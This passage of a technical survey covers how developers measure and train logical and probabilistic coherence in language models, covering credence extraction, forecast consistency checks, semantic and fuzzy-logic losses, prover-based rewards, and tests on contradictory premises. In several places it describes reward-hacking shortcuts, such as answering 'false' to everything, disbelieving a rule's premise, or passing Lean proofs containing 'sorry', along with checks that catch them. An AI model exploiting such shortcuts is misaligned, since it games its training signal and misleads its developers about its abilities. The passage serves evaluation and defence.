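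Logical induction doesn't help with contradictory premises either, because its results assume that the axioms are consistent. If the published theorems included the whole valve report, no assignment of truth values would satisfy them all, so no trader's winnings could keep growing. Every possible market would then meet the criterion, much as every statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic.

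The idea of limiting the trader is still useful. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) considers traders who may combine bets on at most *k* logically related statements. With *k* = 2, a trader can catch a model that is too confident of both a statement and its negation. The valve premises conflict only as a group of three, so detecting that conflict requires *k* = 3. Checking a model against any fixed *k* is feasible, but checking full coherence is as hard as the worst problems in propositional logic. A developer could publish *k* with the scores, just as they could publish a limit on the number of reasoning steps.

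### Reading a credence from a model

Before applying any of these standards, a developer has to get a probability from the model. One way is to ask the model to state its confidence. Another is to ask the same yes-or-no question many times and calculate the share of "yes" answers. Hofweber and colleagues propose a third method, based on the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words.

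They take the question "Is it the case that P?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that express agreement, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". They do the same for disagreement, and define the credence as

credence in P = assent ÷ (assent + dissent).

If replies that agree with a claim have a total probability of 0.45, replies that disagree have 0.15, and evasive replies make up the rest, the credence in the claim is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Dividing by this sum stops evasive replies from lowering the credence. In practice, a developer might count only the replies "yes" and "no".

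Hofweber and colleagues leave replies such as "I am certain that P" out of their formula for credence, so that a developer can compare those replies with the credence it measures. They also let assent to ¬P differ from dissent from P, because a definition that guaranteed coherence couldn't be used to test for it. The formula relies only on the model's answers, so it fails for a model that lies.

These methods can disagree because they measure different things. If a model answers in one word, the share of "yes" answers will approach the assent-to-dissent ratio. If it reasons first, the share reflects how often the reasoning ends in "yes". A model that calculates a 69% chance that the valve is open might answer "yes" in all 100 runs. Its stated confidence would be 0.69 and its sampling frequency 1, and neither would be wrong. Repeated sampling may also reveal very little. When Andrews and Sarkar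 asked GPT-OSS-120B for the same probability five times, it gave the same number every time for 95% of the questions.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) measures how far a model's credences in a statement and its negation are from adding up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, it reports a gap of 0.293 when it uses the probabilities of the first word, and 0.122 when the model states its credences. A developer could make the same model look more or less coherent by choosing which figure to report.

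Technical faults can do even more damage. Dragonevskiy asked models questions in three formats, two of them in Russian. In one early run, an answer option's letter matched the start of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. In another case, a model's reasoning mode took up the first word of the reply. A check that most of the probability fell on recognised answers missed both faults, which were found because the credences from different formats didn't match.

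Researchers have also looked for better credences inside models. Zhu and Yan (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, trained a separate network on a model's internal representations of events and their complements. The recovered probabilities were more coherent than the model's stated ones and close to the true values. The closeness to the true values is the more interesting result, because the coherence comes partly from the method, which imposes the addition rule.

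### Consistency checks on forecasts

Coherence is especially useful for evaluating forecasts, because nobody can yet mark them right or wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about events years ahead, using four checks that measure the size of each violation from 0 to 1.

| Check | Requirement | Size of a violation | GPT-4 violations above 0.2 |
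|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its negation add up to 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Every wording gets the same probability | Largest difference between two wordings | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move the right way, as with a sprint record that can't get slower | Half of 1 minus the rank correlation with the required order | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | Square root of the difference between the two sides | 58.8% |

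The violation rates that Fluri and colleagues reported are out of date, but one of their experiments raises a problem that remains. They instructed GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. The rate of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the paraphrase check, and results on the Bayes check didn't improve. A developer who trains a model on one check can't assume that it will also improve on the others.

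Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the list to ten checks, including rules for "and", "or" and conditional probabilities. They also replaced the separate measures with a common one, the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market whose prices are the model's forecasts. For a forecast *p* of an event and *q* of its negation, the profit is

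−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation get a penalty of about 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but their penalty is about 0.06. The larger penalty is reasonable because the second pair implies that the chance of the event not happening is both 11% and 1%. A second measure, called frequentist, compares a violation with the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulating the world a limited number of times.

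The researchers then tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They compared the profit measure with Brier scores on questions from prediction markets and questions written from news articles. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
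| "And" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on college questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined checks. The frequentist measure correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional-probability check seems to be a real sign of forecasting skill, but the negation check is not a reliable sign of it.

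Even if inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, correcting the inconsistency may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions, finds the consistent set of forecasts closest to its answers, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program corrected for, but not reliably on others, and they were not reliably more accurate.

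That doesn't refute the accuracy argument, which guarantees a better total score for the group of related statements, whereas the program returns a forecast for only one of them. If the model's first forecast was good and its forecast for the negation was poor, combining the two makes the first worse. Dragonevskiy got mixed results from a similar correction to a small model's answers. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% when the correction reconciled statements with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% when it reconciled different wordings.

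The more accurate way to get an estimate also varies by model. *Latent Coherence* compares a model's direct estimate of an event's probability with the estimate implied by its answers about the possible causes. When the two disagreed, the direct estimate was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the implied estimate had the larger average error for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Averaging answers over several wordings of the question doesn't always help. GLM 5.3 and Gemini had the same average disagreement, but much of GLM's came from sensitivity to wording, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's persisted across wordings.

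Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models on stock returns. Each model saw 60 days of returns and estimated, in separate conversations, the probabilities of 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling in a certain range. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores, averaged over events, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, a difference of about 10%, while the guaranteed profit varied a hundredfold.

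Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding the irrelevant sentence "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and a user's uninformed guess of 70% was among the notes that reduced coherence most. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, incoherence almost disappeared. The model could evidently give consistent probabilities when it saw the related questions together, but users rarely ask that way. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

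### Training for coherence

Training on text can make credences incoherent. Dragonevskiy imagines a corpus by two authors with recognisable styles, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly might assign the claim 80% when a question resembles the first author's style and 20% when it resembles the second's. A trader could buy a $1 ticket from the model at 20 cents, sell it one at 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. The model is still predicting the text correctly, because style is evidence of who is writing. But its reliance on style becomes a fault when a user's wording has nothing to do with the answer. More text of the same kind wouldn't remove this fault, so the training objective has to compare answers across wordings.

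Several researchers have proposed objectives like this. Calanzone and colleagues use a related method that penalises combinations of answers that break a rule. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty. It also suggests testing coherence within one assigned role, since it isn't clear that a model's credences should match across roles. LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, is developing a predictor whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities for possible explanations of the data.

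Dragonevskiy has tried such a penalty on small models. The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from its answers to negated questions or to the same question in two formats. The typical profit on new negated questions fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four training runs produced models whose answers were coherent but no longer tracked the truth, and these models scored no better than chance on short chains of reasoning. Some collapsed models gave every statement a credence of 0.5, and others gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

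A second experiment added a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known. Over ten runs, the profit on negated questions fell to 0.0015, and the average profit from differences between formats fell from 0.097 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on the facts alone. The Brier penalty without the trader reduced the negation problem by more than half but did not reduce the differences between formats, so a developer needs both penalties.

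The method was less stable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs fell to 51.3% on factual questions. Before this training, the larger model already looked nearly coherent on most checks within a single format, largely because it was almost certain of everything. A model that gives a statement a credence of 1 and its negation a credence of 0 always passes the negation check, even if the statement is false. Nobody has yet shown whether the combined penalty works on a frontier model.

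For reports like the one about the valve, a developer can avoid relying on coherence alone by using a program that generates each report from known error rates, calculates the right credences, and scores the model against them. *Latent Coherence* does this with inspection logs that give the rate of each symptom under three possible faults. In a real plant, a model that answers 0.69 and one that answers 0.32 may both be coherent. Only the instruments' record of past errors can show which answer is closer to the truth.

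## Turning the chosen standard into a training signal

A program can label the valve report correctly without changing how any model answers. To change a model's answers, a developer can train it with labelled examples, a penalty for breaking rules, preference pairs or an oracle reward. A model can often satisfy these signals without learning the norm behind them, so the developer also needs to know what a model could still get wrong while satisfying each one.

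### Labelled examples

The simplest method is to fine-tune on questions with the right answers. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) took facts from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things, such as Thomas Mann and the Nobel Prize in Literature. They put the relevant facts in the prompt and asked small models to accept or reject a claim. Llama 2 7B sometimes accepted both a claim and its opposite. Fine-tuning on correct answers improved consistency by an average of 14%, and training on single facts also helped with claims that joined several facts.

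Ghosh and colleagues define consistency separately from correctness. A model is consistent if it meets three conditions:

- It answers P and "not P" differently.
- It accepts "P and Q" exactly when it accepts both parts.
- It accepts "P or Q" exactly when it accepts at least one part.

A model can meet the conditions for "and", "or" and "not" while being wrong about every fact. A model that rejects every statement meets the first two and fails only the condition for "not". In this method, only the labels train the model to match the facts.

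The researchers form the opposite of a claim by replacing one of its terms, so "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam" becomes a claim about a place in Iran. The two claims can't both be true, but they could in principle both be false. The measure counts a model that rejects both as inconsistent, even though the model is wrong about Vietnam without contradicting itself.

Unbalanced labels can also teach a model to ignore the question. When Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Macaw on a set of statements, about 90% of them false, it learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. Its F1 score on new statements fell from 0.81 to 0.03.

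Developers can also label individual reasoning steps. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, use the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle to mark the errors in each step, then train a reward model on the marks. This avoids the cost of human annotators, but it works only for reasoning that the tools can check.

### Deriving a penalty from one rule

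Labels treat each answer separately, whereas a rule such as A→B concerns a combination of answers. The penalty that Calanzone and colleagues use, called the semantic loss, starts from the combinations that the rule allows. Let *a* be the probability that the model gives to "the valve is open" and *b* the probability that it gives to "the tank is draining". If the two are independent, the four combinations have these probabilities:

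| A | B | A→B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | *ab* |
| true | false | false | *a*(1 − *b*) |
| false | true | true | (1 − *a*)*b* |
| false | false | true | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) |

The three rows that satisfy the rule add up to 1 − *a*(1 − *b*). The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

−ln(1 − *a*(1 − *b*)).

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, the sum is 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. Raising *b* to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09. Lowering *a* to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.08. The loss is therefore almost the same whether the model concludes that the tank is draining or stops believing that the valve is open.

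A developer who knows that A is true can remove the second option by allowing only the first row of the table. The loss is then −ln(*ab*), which falls only if the model assigns a higher probability to A or B. Calanzone and colleagues call this version factual implication. If A is known to be false, the loss depends only on *a*, so the model can assign any probability to B.

The number of rows doubles with each new statement, so the researchers convert each rule into a compact circuit that adds up the allowed rows efficiently, which takes about 2.5 milliseconds per rule. The independence assumption is harder to fix. It treats the model's answers as independent given its internal state at that moment, and Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias what the model learns.

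The first experiment with the method used Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million parameters. The training data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and rules, and covered only seven entities, while the test data covered 85. In the table, "limited facts" means that training left out every fact that appears only as the conclusion of a rule. The last column gives the share of rules the model follows, counting only those whose "if" part it affirms.

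| Training | F1 on facts | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, but a solver corrects the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Labels, limited facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss, limited facts | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Labels, 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss, 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The penalty helped a lot when labels were scarce but little when most facts had labels. This is a good reason to use it for rules about a plant whose records are incomplete.

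The researchers then trained Llama 2 7B with different constraints. The negation constraint requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

| Constraint in training | F1 on facts | Implications kept | Negations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Factual implication | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The model trained on factual implication has excellent scores in the first two columns, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on both constraints fixed this but lost much of the gain on facts.

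Some of the learning carried over to new material. After training on classes such as "dog" and "boat" from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, the model had an F1 score of 0.72 on facts about 432 narrower classes, compared with 0.21 for the untrained model. But its score on the reverse inference, from "not B" to "not A", fell from 0.84 to 0.59. Training with both constraints on BeliefBank also made Llama 2 somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 52.3 to 62.2, although fine-tuning on labels alone raised it to 116.9.

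### How the reading of "if" decides which belief changes

Another family of penalties comes from fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Fuzzy logic has several formulas for "if A then B", which agree with the classical truth table when A and B are 0 or 1 but differ in between. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) studies what happens when a developer trains a network to make such a formula as true as possible.

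Training follows the gradient, which measures how quickly the formula's value changes with each input. The table applies five common formulas to the valve rule in two situations. Each pair of numbers shows how strongly training pushes B up, then how strongly it pushes A down.

| Reading | Value of "if A then B" | A = 0.9, B = 0.2 | A = 0.6, B = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b* | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
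| Kleene-Dienes | the larger of 1 − *a* and *b* | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − *a* + *b*, up to 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − *a* + *ab* | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| Goguen | 1 if *a* ≤ *b*, otherwise *b*/*a* | 1.11 and 0.25 | 1.67 and 0.83 |

Training with the Gödel formula always changes the model's belief about the tank and never its belief about the valve. Training with the Kleene-Dienes formula changes only one of the two beliefs, and a small difference in confidence determines which. All five formulas express the same rule, so a developer who writes "if the valve is open, the tank drains" into a training program also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how much training changes each belief.

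Some of the pushes make little sense. If the model assigns 0.1 to "the valve is open" (A) and 0 to "the tank is draining" (B), there is little to correct. Yet the Gödel formula still pushes B up at full strength, and the Goguen formula pushes it up ten times as hard.

Reichenbach's formula equals 1 − *a*(1 − *b*), the sum inside the semantic loss. For a single rule, the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of this formula, so both methods push *a* down and *b* up in the same proportion. The methods differ on longer rules. Calanzone and colleagues note that rewriting a rule in an equivalent form can change a fuzzy penalty. For example, "A and A" has the value *a*² if "and" means multiplication, while the semantic loss is the same for "A and A" as for A.

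Suppose training could adjust the two probabilities directly in many small steps. Starting from A = 0.9 and B = 0.2, the Reichenbach formula ends with B at 1 and A at about 0.41. The model has become certain that the tank is draining because of a belief about the valve that it no longer holds. Starting from A = 0.6 and B = 0.3, training ends with A at 0 and B at about 0.64. The rule is then completely satisfied because its "if" part has probability 0. Van Krieken and colleagues describe a similar case for the rule that ravens are black, in which a network that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could end at 0.3 and 1.

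They argue that lowering A, the "if" part of a rule, is often the right correction. Most things in the world are neither ravens nor black, so if a network labels a bird as a raven that isn't black, it has probably misidentified the bird. Their experiment with handwritten digits supports this. They gave a network labels for 1% of the images and rules for the rest, such as the rule that if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit. Without the rules, the network recognised 95.0% of test digits. The Reichenbach formula raised this to 96.9% and the Łukasiewicz formula to 97.0%, while the Gödel formula, which can't lower A, reduced it to 90.6%. Under the Reichenbach formula, 92% of the total push went into lowering A, and 99% of that push was in the right direction.

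This worked because two images chosen at random rarely both show a zero. The same isn't true of valves, which may be open half the time. Where the valve's position is known, the developer can use the factual version of the penalty. Elsewhere, the developer should check the model's answers about A after training.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), a longer study by the same three researchers, reports that the combinations of formulas that improved learning most no longer satisfy the usual laws of logic. A developer who starts from classical logic and then picks whichever formulas train best may therefore end up enforcing a different standard.

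### Pairs of better and worse answers

A penalty needs statements with a known logical form. Preference pairs can use whole written answers, and a prover can replace the human rater who would normally choose between them. Xu, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *LogicReward*, collected about 6,000 questions from eight reasoning datasets and had Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o write a total of eight answers to each. They scored each step of an answer in two ways:

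- Whether the step uses the given premises, judged by how similar its wording is to theirs.
- Whether its conclusion follows, judged by Isabelle after a language model translates the step into formulas. A valid step scores 1 and an invalid one 0.

The total score gives equal weight to the reasoning and to whether the final answer is right. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the highest-scoring answer to each question. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to raise the probability of the highest-scoring answer relative to the lowest-scoring one.

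The method improves accuracy, but by less than the paper suggests. The paper reports an average accuracy of 71.4% for Llama 3.1 8B trained this way, compared with 66.0% when an ordinary reward model chose the training data. However, the eight scores it lists for each model average 68.9% and 67.3%. The untrained model averages 61.1%, so the training helped, but any reasonable method of selecting good answers would have produced much of the gain. When the researchers removed the right answers from the scoring, their method did only one percentage point better than selecting by the model's own confidence. The method may have improved the quality of the reasoning more than the accuracy. In a manual check of 100 correct answers per model, the model trained with this method reasoned soundly 11 percentage points more often than Qwen3-8B.

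A model could also exploit how the scoring handles failed translations. If the translation of a step isn't grammatical, Isabelle can't check it, so the step's score is the average probability that the model assigned to its words. A fluent step with an ungrammatical translation can therefore score much higher than one that Isabelle finds invalid.

The other weakness is that a language model has to supply unstated assumptions, such as that "Dad" and "father" mean the same thing, before Isabelle checks a step. If Isabelle rejects the step, the program may have the language model revise the assumptions until it passes. Some of these additions will be harmless facts, but others could restate the conclusion. An assumption that contradicted the premises would be worse, because Isabelle uses classical logic and would then accept any conclusion. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.60 after revision,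 but this is hard to interpret because the revisions were meant to make steps pass the check. Before trusting a step, a developer should test whether the added assumptions are consistent with the premises and whether they imply the conclusion by themselves.

### Rewards from a solver or proof checker

The preference method uses answers that exist before training starts, whereas an oracle reward scores new answers the model writes during training. Many recent projects use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to the same question and makes the above-average ones more likely.

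In *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model argues each question three ways. It tries to prove the statement in Lean, tries to prove its negation in Lean, and explains why neither might follow. It then answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The training program rewards the final answer and scores each argument separately, so a good proof can earn credit even when the final answer is wrong. The argument for "unknown" gets no reward from Lean because it contains no proof to check.

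Their experiments included a control that more researchers should use. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with ordinary rewards for right answers and another with random rewards. Average accuracy rose from 90.00% to 92.70% with ordinary rewards and to 91.94% with random ones, a difference of about 13 questions in a test of 1,700. Random rewards contain no information about logic, so most of the apparent gain from ordinary rewards may have come from chance or from side effects of the training procedure. Scoring the three arguments separately raised accuracy to 93.67%. Swapping the scores for the proof and the disproof reduced it to 72.75%, so the model was clearly responding to them. The full system reached 96.53%, but it also lets the model repair failed proofs with Lean's help during the test.

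With the valve report, Lean would accept both proofs about the alarm. The developer can treat this as a sign that the premises conflict and have the program apply the rule they chose for that case.

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) rewards a step only if it is valid, consistent with the reasoning so far, and not already implied by earlier accepted steps. The last condition stops a model from earning rewards with endless "or" statements. For example, once the model has written A, it gets no reward for "A or D". On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, this method beat the best method that rewarded only final answers by up to 15.4 percentage points.

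Other projects differ in how they divide the reward. *Rubric as Reward* scores the final answer, the validity of the steps and the format separately, because a correct answer reached by luck and sound reasoning with a mistake at the end could get the same combined score. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean to find the earliest failing step in a proof. In *Logic-Verified GRPO*, giving partial credit for each valid step mainly improved how well a small model's confidence matched its accuracy. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trains a model to write steps in a form that a prover can check, but so far only in first-order logic.

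### Training a model to halt when premises conflict

Most of these projects reward deduction from premises that the developer assumes are consistent. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025, revised 2026) trains a model on contradictory premises and combines all four kinds of signal.

Their basic problem states that Anne is green or blue. Rules imply that she is cold, rough, young and nice, and the model must answer "true" or "false" to each. The researchers alter the problem by deleting a rule that isn't needed, deleting one that is, rewording rules in logically equivalent forms, or adding a contradictory premise, such as "Anne is not cold or not nice".

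They use a halting rule for contradictory premises. Once the premises conflict, deduction stops and the correct answer to every question is "false". In the valve report, this rule would make "false" the right answer for A, for ¬A, and for "the pump is on", which no other premise disputes. "False" can't have its usual meaning here, since A and ¬A both get it, but an operator who read it that way would think the pump was off. The abstention rule that Islam and colleagues use also treats every question the same way, but it avoids this risk by labeling the answer "Indeterminate".

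Training has four stages:

1. The model learns from labelled examples, each of which begins by checking the facts for contradictions.
2. DPO favours answers that detect a contradiction and halt over answers that declare the premises consistent and continue.
3. An invariance penalty discourages any difference between the model's outputs for logically equivalent versions of the rules.
4. A symbolic program works out the label, and the model gets a reward of +1 or −1 for its answer.

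The table gives accuracy after each stage for Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). The first row for Qwen3 covers only the labelled examples.

| Model and stage | Basic problems | Needed rule deleted | Contradiction | Several rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, before invariance penalty | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2, after invariance penalty | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
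| Qwen2, after oracle reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3, before invariance penalty | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.656 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3, after invariance penalty | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3, after oracle reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The invariance penalty trained both models to treat reworded problems alike, but they also stopped responding to changes that mattered. Both models' accuracy on contradictions fell to 0.344. Identical scores are odd for models of different sizes, and the two may have settled on similar default answers. A developer who trains only for stable answers to reworded questions should expect this problem, since a model can most easily keep its answers stable by relying less on the premises.

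The oracle reward restored perfect scores on contradictions because it distinguishes changes that preserve the answer from changes that don't. For the smaller model, Qwen2, this stage mostly recovered what the previous stage had lost. Qwen2 already had perfect scores on the first three tests after DPO. The last two stages together only raised its score on rewordings from 0.635 to 0.773, while the larger model gained far more.

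The comparison with untreated models is much weaker evidence. Without the special training, BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama scored 1.000 on the basic problems and 0.000 on contradictions, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, and Gemma 3 4B scored 43.9%. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to "logic inertia", a tendency to keep deducing after the premises have broken down. But the halting rule is a convention that nobody could infer from the premises, and the paper doesn't include the prompts for GPT-4o and Gemma or state whether they explained the rule. If they didn't, a model could notice the contradiction, reason sensibly about it and still get most of the questions wrong.

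The scores are also calculated differently. The zeros are based on giving a model credit only when it answers every question about a problem correctly, while GPT-4o's score gives credit for each correct answer, which makes it easier to score well by accident. In a sample of 42 questions from the contradictory problems, 30 had the answer "false" even before the researchers applied the halting rule. A model that missed every contradiction could therefore get about 71% of those questions right, so GPT-4o's 56.0% doesn't measure how often it noticed contradictions.

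A model that always answered "false" would score perfectly on the contradictory problems. The basic problems would reveal this, since many of their answers are "true", and the final models get all of those right. A model trained with an intermediate method may have learned to do this, however. Training on a mixture of altered problems without the checking step gave 0.972 on contradictions but only 0.525 on basic problems, close to what answering "false" every time would produce. (Another table in the paper gives the same method 0.000 on contradictions, so the figure may be a mistake.) An exact reward for the contradictory problems alone would teach a model to answer "false" without reading them, so Bao and colleagues go too far in arguing that an exact reward leaves the model nothing to exploit.

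The transfer results need the same caution. The researchers trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters through all four stages and tested it on two datasets it hadn't seen. It scored 98.2% on LogicNLI, compared with 58.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, a large collection of everyday sentence pairs, it scored 89.4%, compared with 34.1%. The MNLI test used only contradictory pairs, so a model that had become too ready to report conflicts would also do well. Scores on the pairs that don't conflict would show how many false alarms it raises.

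### Why Lean rejected most of the "false" labels

Bao and colleagues also considered replacing their symbolic program with Lean, and compared the two on 187 questions from 80 problems, using the labels from before the halting rule. A program translated the problems and wrote the proofs. Lean accepted proofs for 104 of the 105 statements labelled "true", but accepted proofs of the negation for only 30 of the 82 labelled "false".

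The mismatch arises because the labels use the closed-world reading and Lean doesn't. If someone deletes the rule that young people are nice, the premises no longer imply that Anne is nice, but they don't imply that she isn't, either. Lean therefore correctly accepted none of the 20 "false" labels on problems with a needed rule deleted.

Lean accepted 18 of the 30 "false" labels on the contradictory problems. If the premises really conflict, all 30 labels can be proved, and so can their opposites, so the 18 reflects which proofs the program happened to try. A more capable prover would have proved both every label and its opposite, which would make it useless as a source of labels.

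The researchers let Lean verify only the "true" answers and leave the "false" ones to the original program. That works as long as nobody later substitutes one system for the other. A developer who wants "true" and "false" to mean the same thing in Lean as in the dataset needs a separate label for "unknown".

None of the four stages depends on the halting rule, so someone could keep the procedure and change only the labels and preferred answers, for example to "conflicting" for A and "true" for C. The experiment shows that small models can learn a fixed rule for contradictions in short artificial problems. It gives no reason to prefer this rule over another, and Bao and colleagues leave the alternatives to future work.

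### Other shortcuts and how to detect them

A model may be able to recognize the contradictory problems from their wording alone. A template adds the conflicting premise, and in the published example that premise is the only one containing "not". A model could learn to halt whenever it reads such a sentence. To test for this, a developer can add a sentence of the same form that contradicts nothing, such as "Anne is not cold or not tall", and require the model to continue reasoning.

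Agreement on wrong answers is harder to detect because it improves every measure of consistency. Suppose a model answers five versions of a question, getting one right and giving the same wrong answer to the other four. A penalty for disagreement will usually move the correct answer towards the wrong one, which makes the model more consistent but less accurate. Average accuracy can hide this loss if the model improves on other questions. It is better to count how many answers changed from right to wrong during training, and how many from wrong to right, on questions with known answers.

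Other shortcuts need their own checks:

| Shortcut | Check |
|---|---|
| The model gives the same answer to everything. | Pair each problem with a nearly identical one that has a different answer, and give credit only if the model gets both right. |
| The model satisfies a rule by disbelieving its "if" part. | Measure its belief in the "if" part before and after training, on cases where that part is true. |
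| The model halts or abstains too readily. | Report how often it does so on consistent premises, including long ones. |
| The model leaves a gap in a proof. | Reject any proof that contains Lean's "sorry", a placeholder for a missing step. |

In a small trial with eight handwritten proofs, Bao and colleagues found that Lean finishes without reporting failure when a proof contains the placeholder "sorry", so a reward program that checked only whether Lean had finished successfully would reward a blank proof. They give any proof containing "sorry" a reward of −1.

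Checks like these catch only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. The random-reward control that Chen and colleagues ran is more general. If a model trained on random rewards improves nearly as much as one trained on the chosen standard, the developer has little evidence that the standard caused the improvement.

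## Testing models on contradictory inputs

Bao and colleagues trained models to answer "false" to every question about a contradictory problem. Those models would score zero on a test where the right answer to the same questions is "Indeterminate", even if they detected every contradiction, solely because they were trained on different labels.

### One answer under nine scoring rules

The table shows how the standards described so far label four statements about the valve report. The three paraconsistent rows differ in the meaning of "if". The last column shows how each standard grades a model that answers that the tank is draining.

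| Standard | Valve open (A) | Tank draining (B) | Pump on (C) | Alarm sounding (D) | Is "B is true" right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | true and false | true and false | true and false | true and false | Yes, and so is "B is false" |
| Paraconsistent, "not A, or B" | true | false | true | unknown | No |
| Paraconsistent, with modus ponens | true | conflicting | true | unknown | Partly |
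| Paraconsistent, with modus tollens too | conflicting | conflicting | true | unknown | Partly |
| Whatever follows from every maximal consistent subset | unknown | unknown | true | unknown | No |
| Ranked premises, gauge trusted least | true | true | true | unknown | Yes |
| Ranked premises, valve indicator trusted least | false | false | true | unknown | No |
| Halting rule | false | false | false | false | No |
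| Abstention rule | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate | No |

The same answer is right in two rows, partly right in two and wrong in five. (Probability theory would need another kind of test, since it gives B a number. With the error rates used earlier, that number is 0.11.)

Scores for the whole report vary just as much. Suppose a model applies the manual's rule, ignores the gauge, and answers "true", "true", "true" and "unknown". It scores 100% if the gauge ranks last, 75% under classical logic and 0% under the halting rule. A model that answers "unknown" to everything scores 0% under classical logic and, if "unknown" counts as abstaining, 100% under the abstention rule. If a researcher reports only that a model scored 40% on contradictory inputs, readers therefore learn almost nothing about how it handles them.

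### When only abstaining counts

In November 2026, Islam and colleagues published a test that uses the abstention rule. They gave 16 open-weight models three kinds of problem: plain chains of if-then rules, chains mixed with irrelevant rules, and chains with a contradiction. In the third kind, an extra premise contradicts an earlier step in the chain, but the question is about the end, so a model can't find the conflict by comparing that premise with the question. The names in the rules are random strings, so background knowledge doesn't help.

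The prompt begins by calling the model "a flawless logical reasoning engine" and ends by asking for a one-word answer of True, False or Indeterminate. Most models received 40 contradictory problems, half with the contradiction before the chain and half with it after. The intervals below give the range of underlying success rates that fit each result reasonably well.

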